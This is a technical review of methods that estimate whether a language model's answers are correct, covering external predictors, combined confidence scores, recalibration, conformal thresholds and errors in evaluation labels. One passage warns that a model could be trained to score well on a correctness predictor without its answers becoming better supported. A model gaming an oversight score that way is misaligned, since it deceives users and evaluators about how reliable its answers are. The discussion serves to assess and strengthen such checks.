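Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, used 11 features. They repeated each prompt and changed it in four ways, such as translating it into French and back or removing common words. For each of these five procedures, they counted the different meanings among the answers and measured how many words the answers shared. The last feature was the chance that one part of an answer contradicted another. Logistic regression turned the features into a probability:

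probability correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = constant + Σ weight × feature

Suppose the constant is 2, the number of meanings has a weight of −1 and the word overlap has a weight of 1. One meaning and an overlap of 0.9 give z = 1.9 and a probability of 0.87. Three meanings and an overlap of 0.4 give z = −0.6 and a probability of 0.35.

For GPT-4, the predictor's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.96 on four question sets, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the best existing score on each. It had the advantage of being trained on 1,000 marked answers per set. A predictor trained on Llama 2's trivia answers reached an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's, but Pedapati and colleagues did not test whether one trained on trivia works on other question sets. Their marking was also crude, because it counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. "Max Planck" would therefore pass when the reference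 is "Max Born".

The features require about 25 answers per question. APRICOT, which Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, introduced, needs only one because it trains a small language model on the text itself. Its training target is the share of similar questions that the model under test got right. If a model answers two of three questions about fluid ounces in a pint correctly, the target for all three is 0.67. These are AUROCs for trivia and for CoQA's questions about a passage:

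| Input | Vicuna 7B, trivia | GPT-3.5, trivia | Vicuna 7B, CoQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best version of stated confidence | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| APRICOT, question only | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| APRICOT, question and answer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

For GPT-3.5 on trivia, adding the answer to the predictor's input barely improved its predictions, so it was mainly estimating how hard the question was. Such an estimate would be the same whether the answer was "Max Born" or "Arnold Sommerfeld". A question-only predictor is therefore an important baseline, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also includes one.

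Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, train a small open model to imitate a closed one. They then feed the closed model's answer to the small model and calculate uncertainty from the small model's internal scores for each token. The result depends on how well the small model reproduces the closed model's gaps in knowledge, as well as its writing style.

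### Pinocchio

APRICOT trained a separate predictor for each model and question set. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a single predictor on 32,419 answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B. The questions came from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which included images, in subjects such as mathematics, science, law and finance. The researchers favoured benchmarks on which strong models get 20% to 80% of questions right, because these models make few mistakes on easy questions.

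Pinocchio is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts text and images. Its input is the question, up to 800 characters of the answer, and tags naming the benchmark and the model that answered. Its score is the probability it assigns to a token for "correct" over one for "incorrect". Scoring an answer takes about a tenth of a second on a single GPU.

The main comparison used 1,953 answers to new questions, from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5:

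| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |
| Stated confidence and answer length, combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence, as given | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Answer length | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |

Recalibrated stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but separated right from wrong answers poorly. The models stated their confidence as a single number. That format did worse than other numerical formats in the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Wang and Zhang, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.86 on new answers from the four stronger models in the training set.

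The predictor also worked on 13 models absent from its training, with a mean AUROC of 0.814 and a range from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the training, had 0.804. The predictor did better when its training included weaker models. With only the four strongest models in the training, the mean AUROC for 11 unseen models was 0.649. It rose to 0.778 when GPT-5-mini was added and to 0.814 with all seven training models, although each addition also enlarged the training set.

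The scores were less well calibrated on unseen models, with a calibration error of 0.26 for four open models. The researchers marked 100 answers from each model and used them to fit a curve from Pinocchio's scores to the observed accuracy. A smooth curve lowered the error to 0.08, and a stepped one lowered it to 0.06. When Hayes and colleagues left out a whole subject area during training, the ranking in that area got worse, and recalibration corrected the probabilities but did not fix the ranking.

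### Why repeated answers did so badly

Hayes and colleagues also compared Pinocchio with scores computed from repeated answers. They put 700 questions from seven hard text benchmarks to LLaMA 3.1 8B, asking each one ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, SPUQ 0.482, and the best of Lin and colleagues' graph measures 0.553. LofreeCP, the best sampling method, reached 0.574, while Pinocchio reached 0.811. Asking each question 40 times barely changed the AUROC of semantic entropy, which was 0.477. The same software gave 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the low scores.

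The researchers give two explanations for the near-chance results. The model often repeats one wrong line of reasoning, and an entailment classifier trained on short sentences can't reliably group answers several paragraphs long. Comparing only the final answers would avoid the grouping problem. Althoubi did this with other models, and agreement remained a useful signal on difficult sets, so those results don't show that agreement fails on hard questions in general.

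The mixture of benchmarks also favours Pinocchio. LLaMA got 53% of the LiveBench questions right but only 2% of those from SimpleQA, so a predictor can rank answers well by recognising the benchmark. The accuracies that Hayes and colleagues report are enough to calculate the AUROC of a score that gives every answer its benchmark's average accuracy, without reading the answer:

| Score | Main test | LLaMA, hard benchmarks |
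|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the benchmark | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Pinocchio, all benchmarks together | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Pinocchio, average of the AUROCs within each benchmark | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The first row's result is somewhat inflated because it uses the accuracies from the test itself, which Pinocchio didn't have. Even so, it equals Pinocchio's overall result on the LLaMA test. Within benchmarks, LofreeCP averaged 0.63 and semantic entropy 0.47, so Pinocchio is still ahead, but by less than in the overall figures. These averages are rough because three of the seven benchmarks had six or fewer correct answers.

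### What Pinocchio learned

Removing the benchmark and model tags lowered the AUROC on the main test from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model tag lowered it to 0.850, so most of the loss came from removing the benchmark tag. The 0.813 figure is more relevant to users, whose own questions don't come from a benchmark, but it was still measured on questions like those used in training.

Pinocchio does more than estimate a question's difficulty. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. A predictor that ignores the answer would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question, but Pinocchio averaged 0.726. Giving stronger models higher scores could explain this result, so the researchers swapped answers between models while leaving the model tags in place. The scores still tracked correctness, with an AUROC of 0.705. Even after the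 swap, a stronger model's style may be recognisable in the text.

Hedges explain little of the result. Adding or deleting phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, although adding them lowered the average score by about 0.06. Leaving the question blank reduced the AUROC only to 0.805, so much of the signal comes from the answer and the tags.

The mistakes suggest what the predictor relies on. Of the 1,953 answers, 48 were wrong despite a score above 0.9, many of them well written but misdescribing a picture. Another 68 were right despite a score below 0.1, and many of those were very short or had an unusual format. Pinocchio also failed to identify which steps of a solution were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.53.

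### Does predicted correctness measure support?

In the example at the start, one model took "Max Born" from a university record and another guessed it. The question and answer are the same for both, so a predictor that reads only these must give both the same score, although only one answer has strong support. If the first model had cited the record, the texts would differ. But Pinocchio doesn't open sources, so it couldn't distinguish a real citation from an equally plausible invented one.

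The score can arguably still serve as evidence. If 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 turn out to be right, that track record gives a user with no other information a good reason to accept the next answer with that score. This reason depends on the new question resembling the ones in the test. More specific evidence also replaces it, since a user who finds the university record no longer needs to know how often similar answers are right.

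The predictor's score therefore gives the user a reason to accept an answer, but it doesn't measure how well sources support that answer. Training can even widen the gap between the score and that support. The answer key marks "James Franck" wrong, so a predictor improves its AUROC by giving that answer a low score, no matter how credible the reference work that supports it.

Pinocchio's accuracy may come more from patterns in models' mistakes than from knowledge of the subject. A text-only version with a tenth of the parameters had an AUROC of 0.861 on text questions, about the same as the full version's 0.859 overall. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge without this training, was close to chance. A predictor that relies on such patterns can also be manipulated. Pedapati and colleagues warn that developers who know which features a predictor uses could try to make their models seem more trustworthy.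 Training a model to score well on Pinocchio could likewise give its wrong answers the features of right ones without making any of its answers better supported.

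## Combining signals into one score

Stated confidence, source checks and agreement among repeated answers can conflict for the same answer. Anyone combining them into one support score has to decide how much weight to give each signal and how a failure on one should affect the total.

### Symptoms and ingredients

Several signals can be effects of one property. If a model has firmly learned who supervised Oppenheimer, it will tend to give the same name when asked again, keep it when the question is reworded, and state high confidence. These signals share a cause, so they should rise and fall together. Each also has its own errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Leaving out one signal makes the measurement noisier but doesn't change what it measures.

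Other signals are ingredients that together make up a property. A citation supports an answer well if the source exists, contains the claim and is reliable. A source can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so leaving one out changes what the score measures. Averaging them is also questionable, because a reliable source that doesn't contain the claim gives the answer no support. Measurement theorists call symptoms reflective indicators and ingredients formative indicators.

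A support score usually combines two kinds of signal. Agreement, stability and stated confidence mainly reflect how strongly the model favours an answer, which it can do without good grounds. Source checks measure parts of the support itself. It therefore makes sense to average the first three signals into one number, but to combine that number with the source checks under a stricter rule, so that a strong preference can't make up for missing grounds.

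### When strengths can offset failures

Suppose "Max Born" gets 0.70 for agreement, for stated confidence and for support from sources. "Arnold Sommerfeld" gets 1.00, 0.99 and 0.11.

| Rule | Max Born | Arnold Sommerfeld |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Product | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.11 |

Averaging the signals can't separate the two answers, because the Sommerfeld answer's high agreement and confidence offset its lack of sources. Taking the minimum prevents this, because the score is then only as high as the lowest signal. Multiplying the signals is at least as strict when they all lie between 0 and 1, since the product can't exceed the lowest one.

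Strict rules can score a good answer too low. Three signals of 0.9 multiply to 0.73 and ten multiply to 0.35, so products of different numbers of signals aren't comparable. With the minimum, one mistakenly low signal can set the whole score. If each of five independent checks wrongly fails 10% of good answers, 41% of good answers will fail at least one. A cap on the score therefore suits a confirmed failure, such as a source that contradicts the answer, better than a search that found nothing.

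### BSDetector's weighted sum

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, combine agreement with the model's assessment of its own answer. Their method, BSDetector, has four steps:

1. Ask the question once at temperature 0. This is the answer to score.
2. Ask it five more times at temperature 1, with an instruction to reason step by step.
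3. Compare each new answer with the original. Its similarity is 0.8 × (1 − probability of contradiction) + 0.2 if the two match exactly. The average similarity is the consistency.
4. Ask the model whether the original answer is correct, then ask again whether it is really sure. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. The average is the self-assessment.

score = 0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × self-assessment

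If four of the five new answers match the original and one contradicts it, the consistency is 0.8. If the model then rates the original answer "correct" and, when asked again, "incorrect", the self-assessment is 0.5. The combined score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

Chen and Mueller added the self-assessment partly to catch nonsense that a model repeats every time. But the weighted sum limits the self-assessment's effect on the score. An answer with perfect consistency scores 0.70 even if the model rejects it twice, which is higher than the 0.65 given to an answer with a consistency of 0.5 that the model endorses twice.

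The researchers fixed the weights in advance instead of fitting them. Their explanation of the 0.7 weight is puzzling because they recommend a larger value for a model with trustworthy self-assessments, but a larger value gives self-assessment less weight in their formula.

These are the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Question set | Repeated answers | Self-assessment | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
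| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Part of the gain comes from the instruction to reason rather than from combining signals, because the method in the first column lacked that instruction. Without the instruction, BSDetector's AUROC fell to 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.67 on CSQA.

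### SteerConf's product

*SteerConf* (2025) describes asking a model the same question under five instructions, ranging from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the wording. The most cautious instruction tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers", and the most confident one tells it to do the opposite. The method assumes that well-founded confidence should change little across the instructions.

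score = average confidence × confidence consistency × answer consistency

confidence consistency = 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation of confidence ÷ average confidence)

Answer consistency is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. Suppose the model states confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five replies give the same answer. Answer consistency is then 0.8. The average confidence is also 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the confidence consistency is 0.85. The score is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.54.

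A low value on any of the three factors lowers the whole score, so high confidence can't hide disagreement. But a model that follows instructions closely will state low confidence when told to, even when high confidence is justified. GPT-5-mini seems to have done this in Wang and Zhang's benchmark. It correctly answered 96% of the questions about a passage, yet SteerConf's calibration error on those questions was 0.44. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the model overreacting to the most cautious instruction.

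### DiNCo's average

DiNCo gives equal weight to agreement and to stated confidence after normalisation against rival answers:

score = ½ × agreement + ½ × normalised confidence

If a model names Sommerfeld in three of ten replies and its normalised confidence in him is 0.6, the score is 0.45.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine agreement with normalised confidence because a model may prefer one answer when writing and another when judging. On 1,000 trivia questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest in only 592 cases. With access to token probabilities, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.88 on these questions, compared with 0.79 for agreement alone and 0.85 for normalised confidence alone.

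Combining signals also breaks ties. Agreement alone gave the two questions different scores in only 73% of pairs, while DiNCo did so in nearly all of them. Increasing the number of replies to 100 raised agreement's figure to only 83%.

The text-only version did much worse on ranking. These results are for SimpleQA's difficult factual questions:

| Score | GPT-4.1, AUROC | GPT-4.1, calibration error | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, calibration error |
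|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Normalised confidence | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| DiNCo | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The combined score was better calibrated than either part, but ranked answers worse than agreement alone. Giving half the weight to a weak signal probably explains much of the worse ranking. Agreement alone may also have had an advantage because it used ten replies, while DiNCo used five replies and five rivals.

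### Counting the same evidence twice

The odds calculation for copied sources, an application of Bayes' rule, also works for signals. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs with correct answers than with wrong ones. If the signals are independent among correct answers and also among wrong ones, their ratios multiply:

odds of being correct = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio

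Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, which gives prior odds of 1.5 to 1. An answer shows two signals with ratios of 3 and 2. If the second signal partly or wholly repeats the first, its ratio has to reflect only what it adds:

| Relation of the second signal to the first | Ratio to use | Odds | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Partly repeats it | 1.3 | 5.85 to 1 | 0.85 |
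| Wholly repeats it | 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 |

Treating a repeated signal as independent would therefore overstate the probability by eight percentage points. The error grows with the number of signals. Bhattacharjya and colleagues use Bayes' rule to score an answer from its similarity to each of the model's other answers. They assume these similarities are independent given whether the answer is correct, and say they do so to keep the calculation manageable.

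Multiplying the ratios for matching answers can overstate the support, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer. Suppose the odds that an answer is right start at 1.5 to 1, nine other answers match it, and each match has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying gives odds of 1.5 × 2⁹ = 768 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%. But if all ten answers agree for 90% of the questions the model gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong, the nine matches together have a ratio of only 2. The odds are then 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

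An average can also count the same evidence more than once. Semantic entropy, the degree measure and SelfCheckGPT can all use the same five replies, so averaging them with one source check gives three quarters of the weight to agreement among the replies. Averaging also reduces noise less when the signals' errors are correlated. If four signals have equally large, independent errors, averaging them cuts the error variance to 25% of that of one signal. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%.

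If answers have been marked correct or wrong, measuring the correlation between two signals within each group can reveal dependence. A correlation across all answers is not enough to show dependence, because two useful signals should both be higher for correct answers and so would correlate anyway.

### Fitting the weights

Graded answers can also be used to set the weights. Bouchard and Chauhan take a weighted average of any chosen set of scores and tune the weights on user-graded answers. The combined score usually did better than the individual scores, although some of these used token probabilities or a language model as a judge.

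Logistic regression, which Pedapati and colleagues used for their external predictor, also removes much of the double counting. If two signals carry the same information, the regression divides the weight between them instead of giving each the full amount. The division can be unstable, so a signal's weight is a poor guide to its usefulness. Bhattacharjya and colleagues got better results from a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn rules such as "high agreement matters less when answers are long". They expect fitted methods to work best when the user samples replies the same way as during training.

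Althoubi tested whether fitted weights carry over to new question sets. The combination used six signals: agreement, reasoning length, number of hedges, token entropy, the log probability of the answer and a classifier that reads activations. Althoubi fitted the weights on MATH-500, separately for each of eight model set-ups, and compared the combination with agreement alone. Over all five question sets, including MATH-500, the combination raised AUROC by 0.012 on average. On the four new sets, the average change was −0.0003, and AUROC fell for five of the eight set-ups. The largest drop was 0.039.

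Agreement had the largest weight in every case, so the other signals could add little. Some weights also depended on how the model was run. For Qwen3-8B, a high log probability raised an answer's score with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. Only three of the six signals are visible from outside the model, and none of the six was stated confidence. The result is therefore a reason for caution about fitted weights in general, but it doesn't rule out a useful combination of agreement and stated confidence.

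### Turning a score into a probability

A score of 0.71 from BSDetector doesn't necessarily mean a 71% chance of being correct. Recalibration uses marked answers to replace each score with an estimate of that chance. Platt scaling is logistic regression with the score as its only feature, which gives an S-shaped curve:

probability correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The values of a and b come from a fit to the marked answers. If a is 6 and b is −3.5, a score of 0.71 becomes 0.68 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.87.

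Isotonic regression allows any shape that never falls as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score and marks each correct one 1 and each wrong one 0. Wherever a higher score has a lower mark, it replaces the marks with their average and repeats until none fall. This is what it does to the five answers from the earlier calibration example:

| Original score | Correct? | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|
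| 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 1 |

The Brier score falls from 0.19 to 0.10, but only on the answers used to fit the curve. Two correct answers are far too few to show that every answer with a score of 0.8 or more is correct. For this reason, isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling, though Platt scaling can give inaccurate probabilities if the true relation isn't S-shaped. Either method should be tested on answers that weren't used to fit it.

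Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can fix a poor ranking of the answers. Platt scaling keeps their order as long as a is positive, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses a pair.

The combined score also has to be recalibrated for the model it is used on. When Althoubi fitted the six-signal combination on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models, its AUROC on the new question sets was 0.84, close to the 0.87 of a combination fitted on Olmo 3 itself, but its calibration error was 0.34 instead of 0.10. A cut-off that is safe for one family of models may therefore be unsafe for another, even if the score ranks both families' answers well.

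### Conformal thresholds

A user who accepts some answers without checking them needs a cut-off. Conformal methods choose one from marked answers in a way that limits a particular error rate. This version limits how often wrong answers get through:

1. Collect n wrong answers to questions like those in the intended use, and score them.
2. Choose the share of wrong answers to tolerate, α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.
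4. Accept a new answer only if its score is higher.

The guarantee is:

probability that a new wrong answer scores above the threshold ≤ α

With 99 wrong answers and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. A new wrong answer's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the 99 scores. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of accepting the answer is 10%. Ties can only lower this chance. At least nine wrong answers are needed for an α of 10%, and at least 99 for an α of 1%.

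The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old answers and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. A model update, a change of subject or a different way of sampling can break this assumption. Including several answers to the same question can also break it, because those answers tend to be wrong together.

The guarantee holds only on average over wrong answers. If half of them concern trivia and half concern law, the threshold could let through 2% of the trivia errors and 18% of the legal ones. Setting a separate threshold for each subject would restore the limit within each, but would require more marked answers. Separate thresholds still cannot catch every error. If a model always names Sommerfeld with a score of 0.99, that wrong answer will always pass a threshold of 0.95.

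The 10% rate is an average over the possible sets of answers used to set the threshold. With 99 wrong answers in the set, the true rate for a particular threshold varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

A user may easily misread the 10% as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose half of the correct answers pass:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, out of 1,000 answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
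|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 350 | 8% |
| 30% | 70 | 150 | 32% |

The guarantee holds for any score, even one drawn at random. A random score would accept 10% of the wrong answers but only about 10% of the correct ones. A better score accepts more correct answers within the same limit on wrong ones.

### Better rankings, unchanged votes

Combined methods did well on open-ended questions in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, though not all of them and not by much:

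| Method | AUROC, open-ended | Calibration error, open-ended | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.16 | 0.765 |
| Full distribution, averaged over five replies | 0.825 | 0.09 | 0.844 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.13 | Not tested |
| Degree (agreement only) | 0.782 | 0.14 | Not tested |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.17 | Not tested |

SteerConf's tiny lead came from the two Qwen models, where it averaged 0.85 against 0.83 for the full distribution. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, SteerConf trailed by about 0.02. BSDetector did no better than agreement alone. In this comparison, all the methods had the model reason before answering, which removed an advantage BSDetector had in its original tests.

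On multiple-choice questions, SteerConf did worse than methods designed for a known set of options. UF Calibration, another combined score, reached 0.856. It multiplies 1 minus the uncertainty about the question by a measure of how firmly the model keeps to an option after that option's text is replaced with "all other options are wrong". T3, which has the model argue for every option before it states its confidence, reached 0.858.

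Althoubi tested whether confidence signals can improve a majority vote among eight of a model's answers by giving more weight to answers with higher scores. Althoubi tried each of the six signals and their fitted combination as weights, on eight model set-ups and five question sets, and compared each weighted vote with an unweighted one. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

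Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With so few differences, the significance tests had little power, which helps explain why fewer than 14 of them reached the 0.05 level. These results don't rule out a benefit from weighting, but any benefit was small. On the set of 500 problems, accuracy rose by an average of 0.15 percentage points.

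These findings are compatible because AUROC compares answers to different questions, while a vote compares answers to the same question. In this invented example, a model answers two questions eight times each:

| Question | Answers | Score of each answer | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate? | Born 6, Sommerfeld 2 | Born 0.8, Sommerfeld 0.7 | Born 4.8, Sommerfeld 1.4 |
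| Who examined it? | Born 5, Franck 3 | Born 0.4, Franck 0.5 | Born 2.0, Franck 1.5 |

The correct majority answer scores 0.8 and the wrong one 0.4, so the ranking is perfect. But Born still wins the weighted vote as the examiner. Franck would win only if his average score were more than 5/3 of Born's, or above 0.67. So a score can identify the question the model is likely to get wrong without identifying the right answer.

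BSDetector is not a clear counterexample. When Chen and Mueller used it to choose among five answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47% to 69%, but the baseline was a single answer, not a majority vote. BSDetector also gave higher scores to candidates that matched answers written with step-by-step reasoning, so that reasoning may explain much of the gain.

Althoubi's test covered only weighted voting, not rules that discard low-scoring answers before the vote or decisions about which answers to check by hand. In the example, a reader with time to check only one answer would choose the examiner's name and find the mistake.

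## Building the ground truth and testing the score against it

Fitting weights, recalibrating a score and setting a threshold all require answers that someone has already marked. Testing the finished score requires the same kind of marks, so mistakes in them can spoil both the score and the test.

### Labels for correctness and labels for support

An evaluator needs a reference answer for each question to test whether a score predicts correctness. To test whether the score tracks support, an assessor has to judge the evidence for each answer. The assessor sees the question, the answer and a fixed set of documents, but not the reference answer, and decides whether the documents support the answer, contradict it or leave it unsettled. If the only document is the faulty reference work, the assessor should mark "James Franck" as supported. Most published tests use correctness labels, so their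 results apply to support only to the extent that correctness and support are correlated.

A score for the answer a user received must also be tested against that answer's own label. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares two ways of labelling a question. One marks a single answer, which the model writes by always choosing the most probable token. The other takes the majority label of 20 sampled answers. If the single answer is "Arnold Sommerfeld" but most of the 20 name Born, the two labels conflict.

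Reference answers can be wrong too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists human labelling errors among the reasons benchmark results can misrepresent a model's abilities. Another is contamination, where the model saw the test questions in training. A model that has memorised the answers may repeat them consistently, so agreement could look more informative on an old public test than on a user's new questions.

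### Exact matching, people and model judges

Exact matching suits answers with a fixed form, such as a number or an option letter. It typically errs by missing an answer that is there. Althoubi's program therefore recorded answers it could not read separately. Before Althoubi excluded responses that matched none of the options, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test.

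For free text, many studies measure word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the number of words in the answer gives precision. F1 is again their harmonic mean. These are the results when the reference is "Max Born":

| Answer | Right? | Recall | F1 |
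|---|---|---|---|
| Max Born | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The supervisor of his doctorate was Max Born | Yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Max Planck | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Max Born or Arnold Sommerfeld | No | 1.00 | 0.57 |

No F1 cut-off accepts both right answers and rejects both wrong ones, because F1 penalises the full-sentence answer for its length. Recall avoids that penalty but accepts an answer that names two people.

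*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic marking with human marking on 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, each marked by four people. A language model acting as judge (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed most closely with the human markers. ROUGE-L recall came next, with a cut-off that required the answer to contain every word of the reference. Agreement for F1 and for one of the embedding measures depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied between question sets.

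The markers in this study had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. This makes marking more consistent, but it also carries over any mistake in the reference. For example, if the reference answer was "James Franck", the markers would have to reject "Max Born", even if that was correct.

Model judges can be consistent without being accurate. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen grade 996 students' answers to science questions three times each. The reliability of each model's averaged grades was at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect. But with a pass mark of 3 out of 4, these grades agreed only moderately with the official labels (kappas of 0.49 to 0.59). Qianwen passed 50% of the officially correct answers, GPT 69% and DeepSeek 71%.

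The choice of judge also adds noise to the test result. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC could reach 0.04, which is larger than many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges with different models and prompts, and averaging the AUROCs calculated for each, roughly halved the standard deviation. The paper also suggests using disagreement among judges to find questions with doubtful reference answers.

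Adding more judges does not help if they all apply the wrong test. On a task that required text meeting exact constraints, most judges ranked the scoring methods differently from a program that checked the constraints. Comparing an answer with a reference text is misleading here because two texts can both meet the constraints and have nothing else in common. A program is a better judge when it can check the result directly, as unit tests do for code.

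An evaluator can audit any automatic marker in four steps:

1. Draw one random sample from the answers it marked correct and another from those it marked incorrect.
2. Have people mark both samples without seeing the automatic verdict or the support score.
3. Calculate the share of wrong labels in each sample.
4. Compare these shares for short and long answers, for different subjects and for different models.

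With 100 answers in a sample and 5% of the labels wrong, the standard error is about two percentage points.

### Label errors unrelated to the score

Let a be the share of wrong labels among answers marked correct, and b the share among answers marked incorrect. The simplest case is that the errors have nothing to do with the support score, once we know whether an answer is really right. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85, a is 0.05 and b is 0.10. The measured AUROC compares a random answer marked correct with a random answer marked incorrect, which gives four possibilities:

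| Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really right | Really wrong | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 0.85 |
| Really right | Really right | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 0.50 |
| Really wrong | Really wrong | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 0.50 |
| Really wrong | Really right | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 0.7975, or about 0.80. The same steps with letters instead of numbers give the general formula:

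observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove an equivalent result. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, errors of this type pull every score towards 0.5 but leave the order of the scores unchanged. An evaluator who knows a and b from an audit can also reverse the calculation:

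true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (1 − a − b)

The loss can be large. Zhao and Li's figures for GPT imply that a is about 0.31 and b about 0.10, so a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear to be only 0.71. Qianwen marks more strictly, which lowers a but raises b, and the result is also 0.71. The answers being marked were often partly correct, which makes them harder to mark than a name or a date.

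Even a fairly accurate judge can do damage when nearly all answers are right. Suppose it mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Really right | a | b | True AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

In the second row, 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge catches 90 of them. But it also rejects 90 of the 900 right answers, so half of the answers it rejects are right. For a strong model, it is therefore worth having people check every answer the judge rejects.

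### Label errors that depend on length

The errors are more harmful if they depend on something that also affects the score. In this invented example, half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long, so length carries no information. The marker then rejects 20 of the 50 long right answers:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Really right | 50 | 50 |
| Really wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Marked correct | 50 | 30 |
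| Marked incorrect | 50 | 70 |

A score that simply prefers short answers has a true AUROC of 0.50 but would get 0.60 on this test, while one that prefers long answers would get 0.40. Errors like these can change how the methods rank, and collecting more answers with the same marker won't remove them.

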